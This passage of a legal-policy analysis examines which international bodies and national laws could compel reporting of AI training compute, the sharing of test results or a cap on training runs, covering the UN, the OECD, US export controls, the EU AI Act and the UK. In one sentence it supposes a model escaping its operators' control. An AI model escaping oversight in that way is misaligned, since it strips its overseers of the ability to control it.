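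Taiwan has the least assurance that an agreement would last. An agreement between the offices depends on the policy of the sitting US President, and Beijing would keep pressing to end it. Taiwan has lost even a full treaty before. In December 1978 President Carter gave a year's notice to end the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court dismissed the lawsuit that members of Congress brought to stop him.

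## What the United Nations and other international bodies may do under their existing mandates

Governments that do not want to spend years on a new treaty could give the work to an organisation they already belong to, but its founding treaty would limit what it may do. A state can act on any subject, while an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it and some that follow from its purposes.

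### Powers given and powers implied

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN Charter does not mention compensation claims, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring one against the state responsible. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the Court answered that it could, because the UN could not do its work effectively if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together every time somebody harmed one of its staff. The Court held that the UN has powers the Charter does not list if they are "essential to the performance of its duties". Lawyers call these implied powers.

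In a later case that showed the limits of implied powers, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health. The Court declined to answer by 11 votes to 3, as the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* records, because a UN agency may only ask about matters within the scope of its own activities. The International Court of Justice (1996) accepted that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons. But those effects are the same whether or not the use is legal, so the WHO does not need to know about legality to do its job. The Court relied on a "principle of speciality", under which an organisation's powers are limited by the particular common interests that states created it to promote.

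According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, the UN has powers of general scope, while the agencies in the UN system have powers over particular sectors. The UN itself is responsible for regulating armaments.

By the same reasoning, the WHO may study whether chatbots help people make dangerous pathogens and advise its members on how to prepare, but it may not set a ceiling on training runs, even if a ceiling would be good for public health. Mandates can grow, however, because the Court takes an organisation's own practice into account when it interprets the founding treaty. An agency that collected figures on data centres for ten years without objection from its members would have a stronger case than it has today that the subject falls within its mandate.

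### What the Security Council can order

Article 24 of the UN Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and Article 25 commits UN members to carry out its decisions. Those decisions therefore bind all 193 members without signature or ratification, and Article 103 gives them priority over members' other treaties. No other existing body could impose the cap clause on a country that had refused it.

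The Security Council has 15 members. A decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. The Council therefore cannot cap AI training in the United States or China against either government's will. If those two governments agreed on a cap, they could make it legally binding on every other country, provided that seven more members voted for it and no other permanent member vetoed it.

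Before imposing binding measures, the Security Council normally determines under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations or communications. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) notes that the list in Article 41 is not exhaustive. The article does not mention courts, but the Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, and the tribunal's judges later upheld its creation under Article 41. Requiring training runs to be reported would be a less bold use of that power than creating a tribunal.

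Like many treaties, a binding decision of the UN Security Council would bind governments but would not by itself give their officials power over companies. In 1976 a US appeals court refused private citizens' request to enforce a Council resolution on Namibia, because the resolution gave them no rights that they could enforce in court.

### Resolution 1540 as a precedent

The Council usually deals with a specific country or conflict, but it has occasionally required every state to pass laws on a general subject. It did so for terrorist financing in 2001 and for weapons proliferation in Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004. A few months earlier, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had admitted selling nuclear technology abroad through a private network. The main weapons treaties mostly addressed governments and covered smugglers less fully.

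Resolution 1540 treats the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to the peace. States may not help private groups obtain such weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit those groups from making, acquiring or using them, and must control related materials, including at their borders. A Security Council committee receives states' reports on what they have done. The committee's current mandate runs until November 2032, but states' legal duties have no end date.

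A resolution on AI could copy this structure. It could require each state to make developers report runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a committee could receive the figures. The rule would apply to countries that might never join a treaty.

But Resolution 1540 built on existing law. Most states had already renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, whereas no treaty prohibits a large training run. The resolution's definition of a "non-State actor" also excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. If an AI resolution copied that definition, a government could argue that a company with an official licence or contract was exempt, and the definition would not cover training runs by the armed forces. Resolution 1540 also leaves each state to decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective", so under a similar AI rule each state could define a training run differently.

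Some governments objected to this method in 2004, including India, which argued that the Council should not make laws for the whole world. Pakistan, then a Council member, had similar doubts but voted in favour. The objection has some force, because fifteen states, five of them with a veto, imposed permanent duties on nearly two hundred, most of which had no vote. However, Article 39 does not restrict the Council to particular events or countries, and more than 180 states have since reported under the resolution. This looks like acceptance, at least of a rule that filled an urgent gap. A reporting duty could probably be defended on the same basis, but a ceiling on an otherwise lawful industry would go well beyond it.

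### Whether frontier AI is a threat to the peace

The wording of the UN Charter does not prevent the Security Council from acting on AI. Security Council Report calls the Charter technology-neutral because its rules on peace and security concern effects, not the means that cause them. The Council has also acted beyond armed conflict, determining in 2014 that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Such determinations are more political than legal, so the Council has wide discretion, and no court routinely reviews how it uses that discretion.

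Supporters of a finding on frontier AI could point to models that make cyberattacks easier or reduce the expertise needed to make a biological weapon. They could also argue that the risks of a new technology may become clear only after people are using it widely, when a resolution might come too late.

The case against the Security Council treating large training runs as a threat to the peace starts with the fact that a run does not itself injure anyone. Harm would follow only if the model turned out to have the relevant ability and someone then misused it, stole it or lost control of it. In the Ebola case, the Council was responding to an epidemic that had already killed thousands of people, and it did not order every state to pass new laws. A determination that all runs above 10^27 FLOP threaten the peace would also apply to the ordinary business of a few American and Chinese companies,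 including runs that produce nothing dangerous.

A narrower finding would be much easier to defend. If criminals stole a model that could guide them through making a pathogen, the Security Council could treat the theft as a threat without taking a view on training in general. It could also build on Resolution 1540, which already requires states to outlaw assistance to private groups seeking biological weapons. A new resolution might ask governments to share test results on that one capability, which would cover part of the sharing clause but not the cap.

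The Council has not come close to doing any of this. In *Aware but Unwired*, the NYU Center on International Cooperation finds that what AI means for Article 39 has not been fully worked out, and that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body. The Council last discussed AI on 2 September 2026, in an informal dialogue about its practical uses in preventing and resolving conflicts. In 2024 Switzerland and other members persuaded the Council to issue a statement on scientific developments, but attempts to get regular reports on them from the Secretary-General failed, according to Security Council Report.

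At an open debate in September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres called for legal reviews and human accountability in military AI, while the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI (the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The United States has since agreed with China on an incident channel, but this bilateral arrangement is much more limited than a Security Council resolution under Chapter VII.

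### What the General Assembly can recommend and set up

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Under Articles 10 and 11 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost any international question and make recommendations, though under Article 12 it should not make them on a dispute that the Security Council is handling unless the Council asks. Its recommendations do not bind states, but within the UN it can create subsidiary bodies and adopt the budget that pays for them.

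The Assembly has used these powers to start international reporting without a treaty. In 1961 it asked states that launched objects into orbit to send details to the UN, which put them in a public register. A convention made this reporting compulsory for its parties in 1976. The Assembly could likewise ask states for the figures in the reporting clause, and the Secretariat could begin collecting them once it had money for staff.

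The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in 1991, shows the weakness of a voluntary system. States report their imports and exports of major weapons each year. China stopped reporting for about a decade because the United States had listed US arms sales to Taiwan. The same dispute would arise over a register of training runs if anyone reported a Taiwanese data centre separately from China's.

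The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body that works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority despite India's objection. Adoption did not oblige any country to ratify the treaty, and it is still not in force. An Assembly majority could likewise adopt an AI treaty that the countries with the largest data centres then ignore.

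### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

The Assembly's early work on AI consisted of recommendations. By the end of 2024 it had passed resolutions on international cooperation and on helping poorer countries develop AI skills (UN Geneva, 2024), and another on military AI. In August 2025 it set up two standing processes, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

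The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and write an annual report, which may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The panel cannot inspect a data centre or require a company or government to give it unpublished figures. Its mandate covers only non-military AI.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This is a weak legal argument, because Article 13 of the Charter requires the Assembly to initiate studies that promote international cooperation, and a panel that summarises research fits that description well. The objection would be more serious if the Assembly tried to give the panel power to demand information.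 No resolution could grant that power, because the Assembly cannot impose duties on states in this field or give a subsidiary body more authority over them than it has itself.

The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The resolution set the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Participants can compare national rules and describe serious incidents, but the meeting cannot make binding decisions. It too excludes military AI. By September 2026 the UN's new scientific bodies were beginning to produce technical expertise, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, but the Security Council had no regular way of using it.

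The Assembly could widen either mandate with another resolution. For instance, it might ask the panel to propose a standard method for counting FLOP, or invite governments to submit summaries of their dangerous-capability tests, though governments could decline.

### Four organisations with narrower mandates

Several other bodies already collect technical information from governments or set rules for industry. The table lists the provision in each body's rules that would have to authorize compute reporting or the exchange of model information.

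| Organisation | Relevant provision | What an amendment requires |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Statute, Article III.A.5, on safeguards | Two thirds of those voting in the General Conference, then acceptance by two thirds of all members |
| International Telecommunication Union | Constitution, Article 1, on collecting information about telecommunications | Two thirds of the delegations at a conference held every four years, then ratification; it applies among the states that ratify |
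| OECD | Convention, Articles 3 and 5, on supplying information and taking binding decisions | Agreement of the members, since the Convention has no amendment clause; probably unnecessary |
| Council of Europe | AI convention, Article 25, on exchanging information | Acceptance by every party |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most relevant experience, because its inspectors check governments' declarations against what they find on site. But Article III.A.5 of its Statute covers nuclear materials and facilities, along with any of a state's activities "in the field of atomic energy" that the state asks the agency to safeguard. If an AI company built a data centre next to its own reactor, the agency could safeguard the reactor but could not count the chips in the data centre. It could not claim an implied power to do so, because counting chips is not essential to any nuclear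 task. The agency could probably advise other bodies on how to organise inspections. Amending the Statute to cover AI would be slow. An amendment to enlarge the agency's board, which its General Conference approved in 1999, still lacked enough acceptances 25 years later.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, allocates radio frequencies and sets technical standards. Its constitution defines telecommunication as any transmission of signals by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems, which literally includes the traffic between chips during a training run. The WHO opinion suggests that this would not be enough to give the ITU authority over computing power, because the ITU's purpose is to improve communication, which has little to do with how much computation a company performs. The ITU could more plausibly recommend a standard format in which governments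 report data-centre capacity, though its standards are voluntary unless national law makes them compulsory.

The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, is better placed to act. Under Article 3 of its founding convention, members agree to supply the information it needs for its tasks, and Article 5 allows it to take decisions that bind them. AI policy is well within its economic remit, and it adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019. A decision requires the agreement of all members, but a member that abstains is not bound and does not block the others. A decision binds a member only after that member has completed its own constitutional procedures.

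A binding OECD decision of 1981 would make a useful model for the sharing clause. Under it, if a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's guidelines and quality rules, the other members must accept the data when they assess the chemical. India, Brazil and several other non-members have joined this system. An AI version could set common methods for dangerous-capability tests and require members to exchange the results. This would be difficult because AI testers lack the reasonably settled methods that chemists were able to write down.

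When the US Senate approved the OECD Convention in 1961, it specified that the treaty gave the President no new power to bind the country in substantive matters. A President would therefore need another source of legal authority to accept an OECD decision that required the United States to report training runs. China is not an OECD member, so the OECD would need a separate arrangement to collect China's figures.

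The Council of Europe's AI convention, which was not yet in force in September 2026, provides for its parties to exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. Test results on mass surveillance or political manipulation would fit this provision. A FLOP count alone fits less well, and results on cyberattacks or weapons would probably lead to a dispute over whether the convention's national security exclusion applies. The Council's Statute also excludes national defence from the organisation's scope. Any new reporting duty would need an amendment or a separate protocol.

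### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's new organisation, WAICO, is the only intergovernmental body whose founding treaty is devoted to AI governance in general. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". A voluntary exchange of compute figures or test results would probably fall within that purpose. The purpose would not imply a power to cap training, because an organisation can promote cooperation without being able to stop its members' companies from training models.

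Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November only China had ratified the agreement, and preparations for full operations were continuing (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). One ratification is very unlikely to bring a treaty of this kind into force.

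WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Guterres's attendance at the signing ceremony did not change WAICO's legal status. To become a UN specialised agency, it would need an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, approved by the General Assembly. Without that link, it cannot ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the limits of its powers.

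WAICO's membership limits its usefulness more than its mandate does. China is the only founding member whose companies train models close to the frontier. If WAICO adopted the reporting clause, nearly all the important figures would come from China, and the United States would have no right to see them.

### The network of AI institutes

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the European Union and ten countries agreed to launch a network of government AI safety institutes (the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*). The network has been named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. It has no founding treaty and no legal personality, so it cannot sign agreements in its own name or make decisions that bind its members. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, each under its own national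 law.

Because no treaty defines the network's scope, its members can take up a new kind of test without amending anything. They can also stop just as easily, and no institute is obliged to give the others any results. China does not belong to the network, whose members are mostly American allies.

### Where each clause could go

The General Assembly could host a voluntary reporting clause modelled on its 1961 register of space launches. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's position, describes one way this might work. A developer would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the chips would check the notification before granting access to them. The Assembly could designate the Secretariat to receive notices that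 governments chose to pass on, but it could not require the chip supplier's check, which would depend on national law. The OECD could make the reporting clause binding on its own members, but only the Security Council could make it binding on all countries.

The sharing clause would be easiest to carry out through the network of institutes, because its members already test models and can limit sensitive results to a small group. This arrangement would suit friendly governments that accept a statement of intentions instead of a binding duty. An OECD decision could make the exchange compulsory among OECD members once the tests were reliable enough to standardise. A UN panel that publishes its findings would be unsuitable for receiving instructions for making a model carry out a cyberattack, but it could help governments outside the network understand what the published scores mean.

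Only the Security Council could impose the cap clause without a new treaty. It could also create the joint body that approves exceptions, since its sanctions committees already grant exemptions from travel bans and asset freezes. Those committees normally decide by consensus, so if the new body did the same, any of the Council's 15 members could block an exception for a company's training run. The United States and China would each have to refrain from vetoing the resolution, and the Council would have to treat the size of a computation as a threat to the peace. If both governments were willing to accept this, they would probably find it easier to negotiate a treaty.

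## National powers to make companies report computing power or stop a training run

A government that signs the sample agreement still needs the legal power to make the companies that own most of the computers comply, and that power must hold up in court. Most existing powers over AI apply when a company releases, sells or exports a model. This usually happens after training, so a government may be able to block a model's release but have no way to keep a promise about the training run that produced it.

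### The withdrawn American reporting rule

For a little over a year, the United States had a rule close to the sample agreement's reporting clause. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in the sample agreement. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 each.

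The order covered companies that intended to develop such a model, so it applied before a training run began. Developers had to describe how they protected the run and the model's weights, and to report the results of their safety tests. The order therefore also covered most of what the sharing clause requires, although the figures went only to the US government.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President direct industry for national defence. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) traces the duty to section 705, which allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Wilful refusal can bring a fine of $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would hardly deter a company about to spend billions on a training run, but the prison term might deter its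 executives.

The Commerce Department said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring reports, but it published almost nothing about them. That September it proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports but never completed it. President Trump rescinded the whole order on his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

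Another President could revive the duty, because the rescission did not change the statute. Opponents of the 2023 order argued that the Act is about production and cannot be used to restrict anyone. Bullock and colleagues find this dubious, and it seems a weak objection to a request for information. A better objection is that Commerce has mostly used section 705 to survey particular industries. Its previous survey of the AI sector dates from 1994. A permanent duty to report every large run looks more like regulation than a survey, and a judge might want Congress to authorize it more clearly.

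The Act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. In December 2025 Congress extended it by eight months, to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add five years. Section 705 can be used after September only if Congress extends the Act again, so it is poorly suited to supporting a treaty with no end date.

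Title I of the same Act lets the President give some contracts priority and allocate materials and facilities. In theory, an official could use this power to divert scarce chips from a training run that exceeded the cap. But the President may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A cap meant to slow AI down would not meet that test if chips were plentiful.

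The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, has a separate power to order companies to file reports for industry studies. In January 2024, it used this power to question five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their investments and partnerships. The Commission could also use it to ask for training figures, and the power does not expire. But a study collects information once, for the Commission's own purposes, while the reporting clause requires a figure for every run as it happens.

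### Export controls and the June 2026 shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad. The department's rules also treat releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Commerce usually publishes new controls, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

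On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive about two new models, Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart Mythos 5. It required the company to deny access to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening because it could not reliably check users' nationality. The government believed somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration of this method had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

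Two weeks later Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)), but reserved the right to change the requirements again (the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

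It is uncertain whether Commerce had the power to do this. The letter applied to almost all foreigners, but it relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. It is harder to say whether a person who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. A model's weights are plainly technology, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export law. But the weights stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.

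Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the user's position with that of a cloud computing customer. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it has stated that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government would probably point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a practice Anthropic has complained about. But the rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a model's answer a release.

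Rozenshtein sets out a narrower theory. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop controlled items, so a model's answer that helped someone build a cyberattack tool might count as technology. This would justify controls on some answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if the company's filters could not reliably block the dangerous ones, and that was the fact in dispute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

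The courts may never settle this question. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Anthropic complied and then negotiated. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary procedures for challenging federal agencies, so a company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

A victory for Commerce would not give the sample agreement a ceiling on domestic training runs. When an American company trains a model in an American data centre with American staff, nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything. Export law can make the run harder by keeping foreign researchers away from the weights. It can also deny chips to data centres abroad, and under guidance issued in May 2025, American cloud companies may need a licence to train models for Chinese customers if they know of a military-intelligence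 use.

Export law does give the government bargaining power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that developers now know the bureau can restrict access to their models if they refuse to cooperate (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the letters imposing these restrictions do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A developer that fears losing its foreign customers may well volunteer its training figures, but that fear is too weak a basis for promising another government that every developer will do so.

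### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. The President must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. This power goes further than export law in some respects, and the Treasury has already used it to restrict cloud services to Russia. Unlike export law, however, IEEPA does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably fall within that exception. Harvard Law Review concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June order.

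The power fits a domestic training run even less well. Government lawyers could point to a developer's foreign investors as the necessary foreign interest, but that would be a very broad reading of a sanctions law, and the Supreme Court refused to read the same statute broadly in the tariff case, *Learning Resources*. The government could more plausibly use the power for foreign customers of American data centres. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using it to make cloud companies verify those customers' identities and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without completing the rule, which would have covered some of the runs that governments most want to know about.

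Another emergency provision, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, lets the President close or take over certain electronic devices in wartime or a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues list it because the word "devices" might include computers and servers, but they think the government is unlikely to use it. Congress was thinking of radio transmitters. A President might try to use the provision for a few days in a catastrophe, but an ongoing limit on peaceful computation is much further from the statute's purpose.

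### The voluntary framework and the claim that it is licensing

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an AI order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, decides which models are covered based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, not on the size of the training run.

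Developers may ask about models still under development, so the government could learn something about a run in progress, but it cannot demand anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that the framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

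*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system, an argument Conner makes at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Commerce had shown with Anthropic what could happen to a model the government disliked. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive called bad news. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer who had predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order concludes that the prediction was correct.

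This is a persuasive account of how companies now behave, but a less accurate account of the law. The June letter did create a licence requirement, but only for two named models and under the export statute, which the order's disclaimer does not cover. No law made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 without permission. Just Security explains that the order could not have created a binding permit system by itself, because it invokes no statute that would support one. If a developer ignored a request under the framework, the government would have to rely on export law, where it is unclear what counts as an export.

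The difference matters to a foreign government deciding how far to rely on an American promise. That government cannot read the rules, because the administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, finds no published criteria and no legal basis, only government pressure and the companies' judgement that resisting would leave them worse off. Even at its strongest, the arrangement covers only who may use a finished model, so a company could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP without asking anyone and then keep the model for its own staff.

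### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is neither an international agreement nor a law, though Trump called it "morally binding". In the one-page text, the signatories write that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, says a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

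Ignoring the Accord might embarrass a company but would not by itself break any law. The main legal risk comes from consumer protection law. If a company falsely told the public that an auditor had checked its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. An auditor works for the company that hired it and may see only what its contract allows. The government could ask for a copy of the auditor's report, but the Accord gives it no right to one. The Accord also sets no limit on training.

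### California and New York

The clearest statutory duties on American developers come from two states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger to life, it must report the incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety procedures and regularly send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

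The rule on internal use is unusual because it covers models that a company has not released and may never release. But the law does not require a developer to report the size of each training run, and officials cannot use it to stop one. An inspector could conclude only that a company covered by the law had started at least one run above 10^26 operations.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it resembles California's law, though developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited the release, though not the training, of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that prohibition. Congress could override both states' laws, and the federal government cannot order state officials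 to collect figures for a treaty.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill announced on 23 September 2026, would go much further than any of these powers. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *Reason* reported in November that the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law.

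If Congress passed the bill, the federal government would for the first time have express power over the development of a model, whether or not the company meant to sell it. The cap clause requires that power, but it also allows runs above 10^27 FLOP when a joint body of the parties approves them. If the ban covered such a run, the body's approval would not make it lawful, and Congress would have to add an exception. The department would also need a rule for runs too small to fall under the ban, since the reporting clause starts at a tenth of the cap.

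Less drastic proposals include the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency and independent audits. The Center for American Progress also mentions a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. A kill switch law for released models would give clearer legal authority for an action like the June shutdown, but would not by itself let the United States keep a promise about training. The most useful statute for the sample agreement would be fairly short. It would require notice of every training run above a threshold, allow the government to prohibit runs above a higher threshold, and let an official adjust both thresholds.

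### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the Union. The European Commission's main enforcement powers over these models began to apply on 2 August 2026.

| Article | What it provides | Does it apply during training? |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will | Yes, if the developer means to put the model on the EU market |
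| 55 | The developer tests the model, reduces systemic risks and reports serious incidents | The Commission thinks so; a developer could dispute it |
| 91 | The Commission may request documents and information, including the computing power used | Arguably |
| 92 | The Commission may evaluate the model itself, through remote access or the source code | Arguably |
| 93 | The Commission may require a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Not to stop a run |
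| 101 | The Commission may fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For breaches of the duties above |

A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore pay up to €1.5 billion for hiding a large model or refusing the Commission access to it, and few American penalties for withholding information are nearly as large.

The notification duty comes early because companies plan their largest runs well in advance. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a developer should estimate the total computing power before the run begins. Article 2(8) of the Act may complicate this duty because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that notified the Commission, finished the run and then cancelled the release could argue that the Act had never covered it. The Commission would answer that a duty to notify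 a threshold a model "will" meet makes no sense if it starts only at release. The Commission has the better argument for a commercial model, but the company may well have it for a model that it trains for its own use and never offers to anyone.

The exclusions are clearer for models developed solely for scientific research and for systems used exclusively in defence or national security. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to both an army and the public must still meet its duties, but a defence ministry that trained its own model would not have to report it.

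A smaller problem is that the sharing clause requires test results before release, whereas the Act does not give the Commission a general right to approve models in advance. Developers that have signed a voluntary code of practice send the Commission a safety report by the time they put a model on the market, or in some cases a little later. Changing the code could make that deadline earlier for the companies that agreed to it, but covering the others would require amending the Act.

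The Commission has no power to impose the cap. It can keep a model off the European market if the developer does not deal with a serious risk, and the prospect of losing several hundred million customers may discourage some training runs. A company willing to forgo those customers, or to use the model only internally, could continue training. The Commission may adjust the 10^25 notification threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but this can only change which developers have duties, not prohibit training above the threshold.

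### The United Kingdom

Britain's well-regarded AI Security Institute tests frontier models with developers' consent, but no statute entitles it to a model, a test result or a FLOP count. Successive governments have promised a bill on the most powerful models but have not passed one.

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can require information about the purchase of an AI company or its assets, and can block the purchase. The Act does not apply when a developer trains a model with its own chips, because that involves no purchase. Export controls cover some transfers of technology abroad, with much the same limits as in the United States. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, deals with the security of large data centres, which has little to do with how much computation they perform.

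Ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and the regulations must be necessary and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations might let officials shut down a data centre where a model had escaped its operators' control, but they would not support a permanent ceiling on training runs that had caused no emergency.

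### China

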